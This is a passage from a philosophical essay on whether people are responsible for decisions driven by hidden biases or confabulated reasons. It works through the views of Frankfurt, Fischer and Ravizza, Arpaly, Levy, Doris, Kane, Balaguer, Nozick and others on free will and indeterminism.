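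Frank wants to be moved by the desire to hire the most suitable person. He would be appalled to find himself moved by a desire to have a man in charge. If his bias amounts to a desire of this kind, he resembles the unwilling addict, except that he doesn't know there is anything to resist. His preference for a man would then not be his own, which is an uncomfortable result for Maureen.

In *Conscious will, reason-responsiveness, and moral responsibility*, Schlosser suggests a weaker way of identifying with an attitude, which is to accept it as one's own without approving of it. Frank might look back over his appointments and say, with some shame, that he has evidently been favouring men. Schlosser thinks people would often accept such a discovery. But another employer with the same record might refuse to accept it, and it would be odd if his refusal made him less responsible than Frank.

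Frankfurt's account also has more general problems. A father who shouts at his children may wish his temper didn't move him, but most people would still blame him. The philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire about a desire should have any special authority, since it is only another desire. Such a desire can also have a hidden source. Frank's wish to be a fair employer might come from wanting other people to admire him.

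### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give an account that doesn't depend on what Frank thinks of his motives. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they ask how the process that led to an action would have worked if the reasons had been different. They call this process the *mechanism*, and it must have two capacities:

- *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise reasons. The person must recognise them in an understandable pattern across a range of possible situations, and some of them must be moral reasons.
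- *Reactivity* is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. There must be at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the person has good reason to act differently, and she does so for that reason.

This is a version of reasons-responsiveness, and Frank probably meets its conditions. Suppose Arno had a conviction for theft, or Maureen had a degree and twenty years' experience. Frank would notice either fact, and in at least one of these situations he would hire Maureen because of it. His bias gives Arno an unfair advantage, but a strong enough reason can overcome it. So Frank is responsible for hiring Arno, even though he is wrong about what decided his choice.

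The result depends on how we describe the mechanism. If it is Frank's ordinary deliberation, including his bias, it responds to many reasons. If it is only his habit of adjusting the criteria to suit the male candidate, it looks much less responsive, because he would hire Arno even if the two candidates swapped records. Fischer and Ravizza have no general method for deciding which description is right.

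Counting someone as reactive to reasons because he would react in just one situation also seems too lenient. Alfred Mele imagines a man so afraid of leaving his house that he misses his daughter's wedding, although he would run outside if the house were on fire. His response to a fire would show that he can react to *some* reason to leave, but hardly that he could have gone to the wedding.

Fischer and Ravizza add that people must take responsibility for the mechanism, by seeing themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for praise and blame. Someone can do this without knowing in detail how the mechanism works, much as a company's owner can accept liability for a department she has never visited. Frank, for example, accepted responsibility for his judgement long before he knew it was biased.

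### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

If someone can act badly while thinking he acts well, the opposite should also be possible. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is a kind of theft from Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to report him, but when two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says he is white. Afterwards he reproaches himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

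Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves praise. During the journey he has come to see Jim as a person and a friend, and this stops him from giving Jim up. He wrongly thinks he is being weak. If he had lied only because the men frightened him, he would deserve much less credit. Arpaly thinks the credit he deserves depends on the motive that moved him, whatever he believes about it.

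By the same reasoning, Frank is blameworthy if his decision came from not caring enough about treating women fairly, however sincerely he cites Arno's experience. But not every mistake about women comes from a lack of concern. Arpaly imagines Solomon, a boy from an isolated farming community who believes that women are bad at abstract thought. Everyone around him says so, and he has never met a woman who studies. If he goes to university, meets brilliant women and still doesn't change his mind, his error starts to look like prejudice. We could judge Frank similarly, by what he does when a woman he turned down excels at the same job elsewhere.

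Chandra Sripada also looks for the motive behind the action, but he asks whether it comes from something the person cares about. Caring involves more than wanting. A woman who cares about her garden works on it for its own sake, is upset when frost kills the roses, and thinks the garden matters. On this view, an action is a person's own if her cares motivate it.

Suppose Frank is delighted when Maureen gets a better job, and would be upset to learn that he had treated her unfairly. Then his preference for men may be more like a habit of attention than something he cares about. Sripada could say that hiring Arno expressed Frank's concern for the company, but that the bias that distorted the decision didn't express anything he cares about. Arpaly can blame Frank more easily, because she thinks caring too little about fairness is enough for blame.

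### Must people be aware of what makes an act wrong?

Neil Levy thinks these accounts demand too little awareness. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), he argues that people are responsible for an action only if they are aware of the facts that give it its moral significance. They needn't be thinking about these facts at the time, but the information must come to mind easily and be able to guide what they do.

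Frank knows that he is hiring Arno and turning Maureen down. He doesn't know that he preferred Arno because Arno is a man, which is what makes the decision discriminatory. Levy would hold him responsible for hiring Arno but not directly responsible for discriminating. Frank might still be indirectly responsible if he had earlier ignored a warning about his record, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because she chose to drink. Huck can still deserve credit for his lie, since he knows that the man on the raft is Jim, that Jim trusts him, and what telling the truth would do to Jim. He is wrong only about whether these facts make the lie right.

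Levy requires awareness because of a theory of what consciousness does. When someone becomes aware of information, it becomes available to many parts of the brain at once, so she can check it against her other beliefs and values. If Frank had been aware that he was favouring a man, his belief in equal treatment could have stopped him. Because he wasn't, the decision reflected only part of his outlook.

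This is a good reason to judge Frank less harshly than an employer who knowingly turns women away, but it may not excuse him altogether. A person's blind spots can reflect what they value, as when a man notices every slight to himself and none to his wife.

Matt King and Peter Carruthers raise a more basic difficulty in *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness* (2012). Many theories of responsibility seem to assume that people have conscious judgements, intentions and decisions. But Carruthers defends the view that people are conscious only of things like inner speech, images and feelings, and have to interpret these to work out what they think. When Frank says to himself "It has to be Arno", he would be conscious of the sentence but not of the decision. If this view is right and responsibility requires conscious decisions, nobody is responsible for anything, including decisions they explain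 perfectly.

King and Carruthers conclude that philosophers should ask whether their theories require conscious attitudes. Arpaly's theory doesn't seem to require them, since Huck's concern for Jim can move him without his being conscious of it. Levy can answer that his theory requires awareness of facts, such as the fact that Jim is on the raft, and people can be aware of these even if Carruthers is right. This answer works less well for Frank, because the fact he is unaware of is about his own attitude. But he could learn it by interpretation, for example by going through his past appointments, and Levy's theory may not require more direct awareness.

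### What people are able to do

Schlosser argues that the experiments on automatic behaviour and invented reasons don't threaten responsibility in general. He proposes that people are responsible for an action only if they are *able*, at the time, to control it consciously and to respond to the relevant reasons. Someone can have these abilities without using them. For example, suppose a driver, out of habit, overtakes without indicating and causes an accident. Her habit doesn't excuse her, because she could have consciously thought about her indicator even though she didn't.

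Like Antony, Schlosser points out that the shoppers in the stockings experiment had no good reason to prefer any pair. To show that people can't respond to a certain kind of reason, researchers would have to find that people ignore such reasons however obvious they are and however much is at stake. The stockings experiment provides far weaker evidence than that.

Other research suggests that people do respond to reasons. A 2006 review by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran covered studies in which researchers gave people reasons to exercise, wear a seatbelt or stop smoking. The reasons had a medium-to-large effect on what people intended to do and a small-to-medium effect on what they did. Schlosser even finds some support in Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which 26 of 40 people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were the most severe electric shocks available. Many were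 visibly distressed, which suggests that they recognised a reason to stop. When Milgram changed the experiment so that people had to inflict the pain directly and could see the victim suffer, most refused.

Schlosser grants that if the reasons people believe they act on were *never* the real causes of their actions, we would have to doubt that people respond to reasons at all. Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that these reasons are never the real causes, and the study of imaginary homes is evidence that they sometimes are.

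Schlosser's argument is convincing about people in general, but Frank is a harder case. Frank could have hired Maureen, but to correct for his bias he would have had to suspect it, and Schlosser admits that people rarely know when or how such a bias is affecting them. He suggests it may be enough that they could have found out, as when we say that someone "should have known". He doesn't try to settle the open question of how much people should know about themselves.

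However, Frank may not have needed to know what was influencing him. He could have written down how much experience and training would count before he opened the applications. The 2005 hiring experiment suggests that this can work, and so does a study that Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. People in that study read about research comparing day care with care at home, and they tended to dismiss the methods of whichever research contradicted their beliefs. This tendency disappeared among those who had to say which method was better before they saw the results. An employer who knows about such precautions and doesn't take them is easier to blame than one who has never heard of them.

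### Votes that depend on the ballot paper

John Doris takes the evidence of hidden influences more seriously than Schlosser does. *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2018) summarizes his 2015 book. His main example is that candidates can gain several percentage points by being listed first on the ballot. Nobody thinks being listed first is a reason to vote for someone, but some people must have voted as they did because of it, or there would be no effect.

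Doris calls such an influence a *defeater*, meaning a cause of someone's behaviour that they wouldn't accept as a reason for it if they knew about it. Temptation usually isn't a defeater. Doris eats doughnuts against his better judgement, but he knows they are delicious and is willing to count that as a reason to eat them. A voter who picks the first name on the list because it is first wouldn't see that as a reason to vote for the candidate. On Doris's view, the voter's judgement played no part in the decision, so she isn't responsible for it.

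This leads to an argument for scepticism:

1. If a defeater produced an action, the person isn't responsible for it.
2. We may hold people responsible for an action only if we can confidently rule out a defeater.
3. We can't confidently rule one out for any particular action.
4. So we are never justified in holding anyone responsible.

The argument requires only that defeaters be a realistic possibility in each decision, not that they be common. Doris thinks nobody knows how common they are. Many of the known effects are small, but so is aspirin's effect on heart attacks, and aspirin still saves some lives. Small influences can also add up. If twenty of them each determined one choice in fifty, independently of one another, about a third of all choices would depend on at least one of them (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only an illustration, and real influences may partly cancel out.

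The second step is the most questionable. Doris defends it on moral grounds, because it is unjust to blame people for things they aren't responsible for. That is a good reason for caution before sending someone to prison, but the same caution seems excessive in everyday life. If Anna's brother is briefly annoyed with her for watching the comedy without him, he doesn't wrong her much, even if it turns out that the menu caused her choice.

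### Finding out what one values

Doris isn't a sceptic. He thinks the trouble comes from a view he calls *reflectivism*, on which people exercise agency by reflecting accurately on their beliefs and desires and then acting accordingly. He thinks that if responsibility required this, there would be much less of it than we suppose.

Doris proposes instead that people are responsible for actions that express their values. By a value he means a lasting desire that someone lets guide her plans and is willing to cite in defence of them. She may not know she has it. Suppose a man hurts a friend's feelings and believes he was only being honest, when in fact he wanted to be cruel. Doris thinks the friend can rightly hold the man responsible, since he acted on what mattered to him.

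We can seldom tell from a single action whether it came from a value, so Doris looks for patterns over months or years. If someone keeps giving away part of a small income, she is unlikely to be doing it by accident every time, and we can be fairly confident that she values generosity. Other people often see these patterns first. A friend may point out that a man always comes home miserable from his "dream job", and the two of them may work out what he really wants.

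Conversation also helps people to act on their values. Doris's example is psychotherapy, which tends to work better when the client and therapist get on well, while the theory the therapist follows matters much less. He infers that clients can improve their lives without an accurate picture of their own minds. (He also gives a role to the stories people tell about themselves.)

Being wrong about oneself can be useful. In one study, married people put their chances of divorce at 10% on average, and the most common answer was zero, although researchers' estimates often fall between 40% and 60%. Doris suggests that such optimism may encourage couples to work at their marriages. But these people are wrong about their future, and their example doesn't show that people benefit from being wrong about why they decided something. If Frank's confidence in his own fairness stops him from checking his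 decisions, it makes him worse at acting on his values.

### Problems for Doris's answer

One problem is that biases also produce patterns. Suppose Frank makes twelve appointments, each time choosing between a man and a woman who are equally good, and picks the man eleven times. If sex made no difference, he would pick at least eleven men in only about one in 315 such series. So the pattern is strong evidence that something systematic influences his choices, but that could be a defeater that operates every time rather than one of his values. To tell which it is, we have to know whether Frank would defend it.

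That is hard to find out, because people have an obvious motive to disown a prejudice. Doris notes that people too often deny treating something as a reason when they do. If Frank secretly thinks that men make better security chiefs, the bias may well be one of his values, and he is responsible for acting on it. If he would honestly reject the bias, it is a defeater, so it seems he isn't responsible for the decision at all. Maureen would then have nobody to blame, because Frank sincerely believes in equality. Levy's view is easier to accept here, since Levy can at least hold Frank responsible for hiring Arno.

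Schlosser's distinction between having an ability and using it raises another objection. Doris says that a voter swayed by the ballot order hasn't responded to reasons, so she wasn't responsible by the standards of philosophers like Fischer and Ravizza. But those standards don't require her to respond to reasons every time. If she would have chosen differently had she learned that her candidate took bribes, she was able to respond to reasons, and could be responsible for a vote that the ballot order tipped. Doris acknowledges that hidden influences like this are often easy to disregard once someone points them out. For Schlosser, that would be evidence that the voter had the ability all along.

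Conversation can also make people's self-knowledge worse. Frank's colleagues may share his bias and assure him that experience was what mattered. In a commentary published with Doris's summary, the philosopher Mark Alfano largely agrees with him but warns that a bad listener can talk someone into an unflattering or incoherent picture of herself. In another commentary, Bree Beal and Philippe Rochat accept the criticism of reflectivism but complain that Doris neglects people's evolved tendencies. If some of what people value comes from these tendencies, talking to others can't fully explain what they value.

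### If people often confabulate

A person can be mistaken about why she made a decision even when nothing alien to her produced it. Suppose a woman says she moved to Leeds for the salary, but she actually moved to live near her daughter. If she says this sincerely, she is confabulating. But she loves her daughter, would gladly accept being near her as a reason, and would not have moved if her daughter had lived elsewhere. On nearly all of these accounts, the decision was as much her own as if she had explained it correctly.

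How much frequent confabulation would matter therefore depends on what it hides:

| Account | When a decision isn't one's own | If people often confabulate |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | The person doesn't want to act on the desire that moves her | Many decisions fail if people would reject their real motives |
| Fischer and Ravizza | The process behind it can't respond to reasons | Little changes |
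| Arpaly | It doesn't reflect how much she cares about what matters morally | Little changes |
| Sripada | It doesn't come from anything she cares about | Little changes |
| Levy | She is unaware of the facts that make it right or wrong | People are less often responsible for what their hidden motives add |
| Schlosser | She couldn't control it consciously or respond to the relevant reasons | Little changes unless stated reasons are never the real ones |
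| Doris | It has a cause that she would reject as a reason | It depends how often the hidden cause is one she would reject |

Frankfurt's account depends most on confabulation being rare, at least when people would reject the hidden motive. If Frank approves of one desire while another moves him, we can't tell from his approval whether the decision was his. Levy requires much less, only that people be right about the morally important facts. The accounts based on reasons-responsiveness and caring are compatible with frequent confabulation, because on those accounts ownership depends on what moved people or could have moved them, not on what they say moved them.

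Nobody in this debate asks, as Harris does, for an explanation of why a reason had the force it did. Even Levy would let Anna's brother blame her for watching the comedy, provided she was aware that she had promised to save it for him. She wouldn't need to know whether she broke the promise because the film was light or because it came first in the menu.

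## Can a free choice lack an explanation of why it went one way?

Harris asks why one reason outweighed another. Many libertarians answer that for some free choices nothing in the past settles this, so nobody could explain it, however well they knew themselves.

Their standard example comes from the philosopher Robert Kane, who developed his theory in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996). A businesswoman hurrying to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She thinks she should stop and call for help, but she also badly wants to get to the meeting and make a sale. She hesitates, then stops.

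### Why she helped, and why she didn't walk on

Suppose the choice was undetermined, so that everything up to that moment, including her thoughts and the events in her brain, could also have led to her walking on. We can still explain that she helped because somebody was being hurt and she cares about that. But a contrastive explanation of why she helped *rather than* walking on has to include something that would have been different if she had walked on, and nothing before the choice would have been different. Her concern for the victim and her ambition would both have been there either way.

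Undetermined events can have some contrastive explanations. Philosophers often cite paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis that only a minority of patients develop. If Jones had syphilis and Smith didn't, that difference explains why only Jones has paresis, even though he might easily have escaped it. But Jones's syphilis can't explain why he has paresis when Brown, who also had untreated syphilis, doesn't. Similarly, the businesswoman's conscience may explain why she stopped when a callous colleague would have walked past. Her past may also explain why she considered only these two options and how likely she was to choose each, but it can't explain why she chose one when she might just as well have chosen the other.

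Libertarians should then expect the unexplained-force claim to be true. If Harris asks the businesswoman why her concern for the victim outweighed her ambition, she will eventually be unable to answer. A determinist would say that her brain or her past contains an answer she doesn't know, while a libertarian would say that there is nothing more to know. Both predict that she will be unable to answer, so her failure to do so isn't evidence for either view.

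### What makes one reason win?

Kane argues in his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will*, by Fischer, Kane and colleagues, that a choice needn't be an accident just because nothing settles it in advance. He agrees with Strawson that people who act on a character they had no part in forming aren't ultimately responsible for what they do. But he thinks the regress can stop at choices that form a person's will instead of expressing it.

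Kane's example is an assassin who has decided to shoot a prime minister. If the assassin's arm jerks and he hits an aide, that is an accident, so there is only one thing he could have done on purpose. But if he has a pang of conscience just before firing, he could shoot or stop, and he would do either intentionally and for a reason. Kane calls choices like this *self-forming actions*. He thinks only these have to be undetermined. Later actions can follow inevitably from the character that these earlier choices helped to form.

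Kane suggests that the businesswoman's brain contains two competing networks of neurons, one working towards a decision to help and the other towards a decision to go on. They interfere with each other, and this causes chaotic activity, which might magnify quantum events in single neurons until they affect whole networks. She has chosen when one network reaches a threshold. Because she was making both efforts, she has done something she was trying to do whichever one succeeds, and in choosing she endorses the reasons for it.

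On this theory, chance hinders each effort but doesn't cause the choice. Kane compares it to a vaccine, which lowers the probability of catching a disease. If a vaccinated person catches the disease anyway, the vaccine didn't cause her illness. He also imagines a husband who swings his arm at a glass table in a rage. Random events in his nerves might keep him from breaking it, but if he does break it, "Chance did it, not me" is a poor excuse.

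Kane argues that trying to do two incompatible things, though it may seem irrational, can make sense for someone who cares deeply about both and wants to give each a fighting chance. He admits that the choice remains somewhat arbitrary, because the person's earlier reasons weren't conclusive. He calls it a "value experiment" whose justification lies in the future. The chooser is like a novelist whose heroine reaches a crisis before the earlier chapters have settled how she would act.

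In *Libertarianism*, the philosopher Mark Balaguer (2023) gives a simpler account that doesn't need two efforts. The account, which he developed in a 2010 book, is about *torn decisions*. In a torn decision, a person has reasons for several options, has no conscious belief about which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. Ralph, for example, orders chocolate pie when he is equally drawn to apple. Taking one of ten identical cans of soup isn't a torn decision, because nobody feels torn about it. Some torn decisions are important, such as whether to accept an exciting job in a city one dislikes when the deadline has arrived.

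Suppose that just before Ralph chooses, the probability of each pie is about a half, and nothing outside his conscious reasons and thoughts significantly affects which he picks. Balaguer thinks Ralph is then the author of his choice, because he made it consciously and nothing made him choose chocolate. Indeterminism only guarantees the absence of anything that would destroy this control, such as an unconscious compulsion, and doesn't produce the control itself. Balaguer and Doris therefore worry about the same kind of hidden influence, although Doris accepts causes that a person would endorse.

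*Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom* (Balaguer, 2025) adds that when one option seems clearly best, the choice is determined or nearly so, and that nobody should want it otherwise. Balaguer's theory therefore accounts for only part of what Harris describes. Harris thinks we can't explain the force of *any* reason, even one that settled the matter easily. Balaguer would expect these easy choices to have a nearly complete explanation, whether or not the person knew it.

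One might object that if Ralph's choice was undetermined, then quantum events in his neurons settled it, and he didn't. Balaguer replies that these events were parts of his decision. When a baseball breaks a window, it is true both that the impact breaks it and that the subatomic events making up the impact break it. This answers the worry that a random event happened first and then pushed Ralph into a choice. It is less clear that the reply shows Ralph was in control, since a random event doesn't obviously come under someone's control by being part of his decision.

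### Giving reasons their weight

Kane and Balaguer describe how a person can choose between reasons that are already strong. Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), suggests that reasons may have no exact strength until someone decides. The businesswoman has a reason to help and a reason to go on, and she doesn't choose whether they count as reasons. But in his view, neither outweighs the other until her choice gives it more weight.

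Nozick distinguishes being caused from being causally determined. If she helps, her concern for the victim causes her to do so, and if she goes on, her ambition does. Either way, we could correctly identify the cause afterwards, though nothing determined beforehand which reason it would be. Nozick compares this to the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a system has no definite state until somebody measures it. He offers this only as an analogy and doesn't claim that quantum mechanics produces free will.

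The new weights outlast the decision. Nozick compares them to legal precedents, which later courts follow unless they find grounds to overturn them. The businesswoman who once put a stranger's safety before a sale is tentatively committed to doing so again. Nozick adds that a test of what someone prefers may create the preference it seems to reveal.

This suggests another way to understand the study of imaginary homes, in which people's reports largely matched the weights that best fitted their hundred choices. Some participants may have had no settled view about kitchens and floor space when they began, and their first few choices could have set a precedent for the rest. Their reports would then accurately describe weights they had created by choosing. The study wasn't designed to test this. Researchers could check whether people's weights become steadier after the first few choices, although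 that could also happen because people are getting used to the task.

If nothing makes the businesswoman give more weight to one reason, her decision still seems arbitrary. Nozick answers that a decision can support itself. She might adopt the principle that people's safety comes before business, which also tells her to give more weight to her concern for the victim. But she could equally have adopted the principle that her career comes first, which would have supported the opposite decision. So the fact that her decision supports itself can't explain why she made it rather than the opposite one. Nozick had doubts about this answer too, and in the end he didn't accept the theory.

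The Harvard course handout *Nozick's Philosophical Explanations* (2019) raises another difficulty. If her *accepting* one set of reasons causes her to help, we can ask what causes her to accept it. If nothing does, the theory contains an uncaused event after all. If something does, Nozick seems to need another undetermined weighting to explain that, which threatens the regress of reasons for a reason's force.

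### Explaining an action without settling it beforehand

Critics of libertarianism often argue that if a person's reasons explain an action, something must have determined it. Carl Ginet rejects this assumption in the chapter *Reasons Explanation of Action* (1990). He thinks a reason can explain an action even if no law of nature connects the two. The connection is instead the person's intention, while acting, that this action serve a particular desire.

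The woman in the earlier example could hoover early either to save time or to annoy her neighbour. On Ginet's account, saving time is her reason if she intends her hoovering to save time and doesn't intend it to annoy her neighbour. Davidson would say that the wish to save time must also have caused the hoovering. Ginet disagrees, so for him she could have had exactly the same past and stayed in bed. Her reason explains why she hoovered, but not why she did that instead of staying in bed.

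The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* reports the common objection that theories like Ginet's don't explain what a person's control over her action consists in. Ginet relies partly on the feeling that an action is one's own doing. But people can have this feeling about things they didn't do, so it doesn't guarantee control.

Timothy O'Connor and other defenders of *agent causation* say that the businesswoman herself, and not merely some desire or brain event in her, causes her decision. Nothing else makes her cause it. This view appeals to anyone who thinks the agent has disappeared from Kane's and Balaguer's theories, because she now makes the choice go one way. But to explain why she caused a decision to help rather than a decision to go on, its defenders can cite only reasons that she would have had in either case. Kane thinks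 agent causation leaves the original mystery unsolved and adds another.

Pereboom raises a related objection to Balaguer's theory. On that theory, nothing caused Ralph to choose chocolate pie rather than apple, so Ralph didn't cause it either, and it seems he wasn't in control of which pie he chose. Balaguer replies that Ralph may lack one kind of control but have another that is still worth wanting. He thinks that whether this is enough for "real" moral responsibility depends on what ordinary people mean by the phrase. That is unlikely to satisfy Pereboom, who wants to know whether anyone deserves to suffer for a choice, because finding out how people use a phrase doesn't seem to answer that question.

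### Chance in what comes to mind

Chance could also operate before the choice. In *two-stage models*, an idea often traced to William James, chance affects which possibilities come to mind, and the person then selects among them. In the model Dennett sketched on behalf of libertarians in 1978, a partly undetermined process brings considerations to mind, the person discards those that seem irrelevant, and her decision follows from the rest. Mele, who calls his version modest libertarianism, argues that a little chance at this stage takes away no control people would otherwise have had, because nobody completely controls what comes to mind even if determinism is true.

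Suppose Anna is about to put on the comedy, and there is a 60% chance that she'll remember promising her brother to save it. She will certainly choose the thriller if she remembers and the comedy if she doesn't. If she chooses the thriller, her choice has a contrastive explanation, which is that she chose it rather than the comedy because she remembered her promise. But there is no contrastive explanation of why she remembered.

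Harris and the two-stage theorists therefore both start from the unchosen-thoughts claim. Harris thinks it counts against free will, but in a two-stage model the arrival of unchosen thoughts keeps the future open. Harris could reply that Anna didn't choose to remember, and that everything else followed from her remembering. But she isn't entirely passive even at the first stage. Asking herself whether she has forgotten anything might raise her chance of remembering from 60% to 90%, though she would first have to think of asking.

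According to Information Philosopher, a website that defends two-stage models, Kane has a different objection to them: once the considerations are in, only one decision is possible, so the person has no alternative at the moment of choosing. The website answers that no chain of causes fixed the decision before she began to deliberate. That's true, but the break in the chain comes where she has the least control, in something that mostly happens to her. Two-stage models still explain choices better than Kane's theory does. Balaguer also sees serious problems with them, and he notes that Dennett and Mele developed such models without endorsing them.

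### A thousand replays

Suppose God returns the universe 1,000 times to the moment just before the businesswoman chooses. She helps in 600 replays and goes on to her meeting in 400. Peter van Inwagen uses a similar thought experiment to argue that undetermined choices look like chance. In his version, which Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes, Alice tells the truth in 493 of the first 1,001 replays and lies in 508. He thinks that as the replays continue, we will become convinced that the result of the next one is a matter of chance.

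The businesswoman likewise enters the next replay with a 60% chance of helping. Until she chooses, nothing about her differs between the replays in which she helps and those in which she doesn't. It is hard to see what she could do to make sure the next replay is one of the 600 in which she helps. Van Inwagen thinks the problem remains even if she causes her decision to help in O'Connor's special sense, because she would still cause it in some replays and not in others.

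Van Inwagen believes in free will and thinks determinism rules it out, but he can't explain how an undetermined choice could be up to anyone, so he calls free will a mystery. *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, a defence of his position, argues that this is a special problem for libertarians. They say that determinism would deprive people of an important kind of control, so they ought to be able to explain how indeterminism helps provide it.

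Mele makes a similar point without replays. He compares two people in different possible worlds who have exactly the same past. Two businesswomen have had the same upbringing, thoughts and struggle with conscience, but one stops to help and the other walks on. If nothing about them explains the difference, it looks like luck, and it then seems unfair to praise one and blame the other. Harris states the general worry more bluntly, remarking that randomness contains no will.

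James had imagined a replay in 1884 and drawn a more cheerful conclusion. He pictures himself walking home along one of two streets. Then the powers governing the universe erase the ten minutes of that walk, and he takes the other street. He thinks nobody looking at the two walks afterwards could tell which was the rational choice and which the accident, because each would make sense.

Balaguer also thinks we should expect the results to vary. If Ralph is really torn between two pies, he'll order chocolate in about 50 of 100 replays, and Ralph makes the choice in every replay. The businesswoman helps in 600 of 1,000 replays. If her chances were exactly even, she would help between about 470 and 530 times in 95% of such series, so 600 is far too many for even chances. If she felt evenly torn, something other than her conscious reasons was probably tilting her towards helping, and Balaguer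 would then count her choice as only partly free.

His reply shows that a person can make a choice in every replay and still choose differently in some of them. But a coin would also land heads about 50 times in 100 tosses, so we can't tell from the numbers whether Ralph has any more control over his choice than a coin has over how it lands.

Pruss (2022), in a blog post on the replay argument against agential control, argues that the frequencies of the businesswoman's choices across replays can't be evidence against control either. A libertarian would take the same choice in every replay as evidence that she wasn't in control, and results with no pattern at all wouldn't suggest that she was. The possible results can't all be evidence against control, so a steady mixture must be neutral or slightly favour it. A commenter on the post objects that somebody might freely make the same choice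 every time. Pruss's argument is a good reason not to treat the frequencies as evidence of mere chance, but it doesn't show what her control consists in, which is what van Inwagen wants to know.

Kane denies that luck of this kind removes responsibility. He imagines three assassins whose chances of hitting their targets are 50%, 80% and 100%, because the first two have randomly unsteady arms. All three succeed, and he thinks it would be absurd to sentence them to 50, 80 and 100 years in prison. He concedes that indeterminism reduces a person's control over each thing she is trying to do. But in the businesswoman's case the interference comes from her own wish to do the opposite, and without that wish she wouldn't have a real alternative.

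The assassins had already decided what to do before chance came into it, whereas the businesswoman's decision is itself undetermined. Kane responds that she was trying to make both decisions. But a gambler who backs both horses in a two-horse race is sure to have backed the winner deliberately, and he still has no influence over which horse wins. Kane can reply that the businesswoman, unlike the gambler, makes both efforts herself. That makes the result something she did, but it doesn't give her any way to ensure that the better effort succeeds.

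Other libertarians say that the businesswoman's reasons do explain the difference. McCall and Lowe argue that a reason is decisive if the person acted on it, even though it didn't force her to. On this view, the businesswoman helped rather than going on because she acted on her concern for the victim and not her ambition. Audrey Anton, who argued in 2025 that undetermined rational actions aren't random, thinks critics are wrong to demand a further reason for acting on that reason.

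This is a fair reply to anyone who says the choice had no reason behind it, since acting out of concern for a stranger is unlike a random twitch. But "she acted on her concern for the victim" is nearly a description of the choice we wanted to explain, so it doesn't answer Mele's comparison. One businesswoman acts on her concern and the other acts on her ambition, and nothing about them before that moment explains the difference.

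Fiorello (2025) tries to strengthen Kane's theory by combining it with a narrative view of personal identity. This might help explain how someone makes a choice part of her life once she has made it. But both of Mele's businesswomen could do that, so it is less clear how the narrative view would remove the luck in the choice itself.

### Could introspection or a brain scan decide?

Nozick says that it sometimes feels as if the weight of our reasons is up to us. Balaguer doesn't consider such feelings evidence that any choice is undetermined. Indeterminism is a claim about subatomic physics, and he thinks our intuitions are no more likely to be right about it than about the number of planets orbiting Alpha Centauri.

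Ralph can know that he feels torn, but he can't tell by introspection whether his chances are even or some unconscious influence has already determined that he will choose chocolate, because he would feel the same in both cases. Introspection couldn't refute these theories either. Kane doesn't claim that people notice themselves making two efforts. He compares the efforts to vision, in which the brain processes an object and its background separately without our awareness.

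That protects his theory from objections based on introspection, but it makes Harris harder to answer. If the businesswoman doesn't notice the two efforts, Harris can count them among the hidden processes that produce her decision and ask why they are *hers*. Kane answers that they belong to the system of motives by which she defines herself, but many compatibilists could say the same without indeterminism.

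Balaguer's theory makes a definite claim about what happens just before a torn decision, so evidence about the brain could count against it. The most difficult result for him comes from the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes, who scanned people's brains while they chose between a left and a right button. Seven to ten seconds before they consciously chose, activity in two regions predicted which button they would press. If a decision is already settled that early, it isn't undetermined at the moment of choice.

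But the predictions were right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Balaguer notes that the two regions are associated with forming and storing plans. He suggests that perhaps 20% of the participants unconsciously planned which button to press, much as people told not to think about chess find themselves thinking about it. In 100 decisions, the predictions would be right for all 20 of the planned ones and, by luck, for half of the other 80, for a total of 60.

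Balaguer's explanation fits the results, but so does the idea that earlier brain activity slightly influences every decision. A larger study could distinguish the two. If Balaguer is right, the scanner should predict some people's choices very well and do no better than guessing with the rest. If every decision is slightly biased, it should do a little better than guessing for everyone. But brain scans are blurred and noisy, so a poor prediction might only mean that the scanner missed activity that settled the choice. Failing to predict torn decisions would therefore never prove them undetermined, though predicting nearly all of them accurately would be strong evidence against Balaguer.

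The stockings experiment, in which position swayed people's choices between identical pairs, gives him some reason to worry. These weren't torn decisions in his sense, because the shoppers believed one pair was better. But the experiment suggests that a trivial influence can affect a choice between nearly equal options, and torn decisions may be especially open to such influences.

Balaguer accepts that hidden influences determine many torn decisions and claims only that they may not determine all of them. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues in *Determined* (2023) that earlier causes, from hormones to childhood, shape everything people do. Balaguer replies that such causes could guarantee that Ralph will be torn between two pies without settling which he orders. He adds that neuroscientists already treat neural firing as probabilistic, although nobody knows whether the underlying events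 are really undetermined. He sees no good reason to believe or to deny that some torn decisions are undetermined in the way his theory requires.

If neuroscientists found undetermined decisions, Sapolsky would have to give up his claim that earlier causes settle everything. Van Inwagen's and Mele's arguments would be unaffected, because they already assume that the choice is undetermined.

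## Can an explanation given afterwards make a decision one's own?

Harris looks for a decision's author at or before the moment of deciding, as do most of his critics. But people also explain their decisions afterwards. Suppose Anna put on the comedy because it came first in the menu, but the next morning she sincerely tells her colleague that she wanted something light. Her explanation is false, but she may now think of herself as someone who likes light films after a long week, and next Friday she may choose one for that reason. Several philosophers and psychologists think people partly make themselves who they are in this way, even when their stories about the past are false.

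### Learning from one's own behaviour

In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) asks why people would have evolved to rationalize. By this he means that someone acts, makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and then adopts them. This looks foolish because it seems backwards. A man who wants the biscuits in the kitchen but wanders into the living room shouldn't conclude that the biscuits are in the living room.

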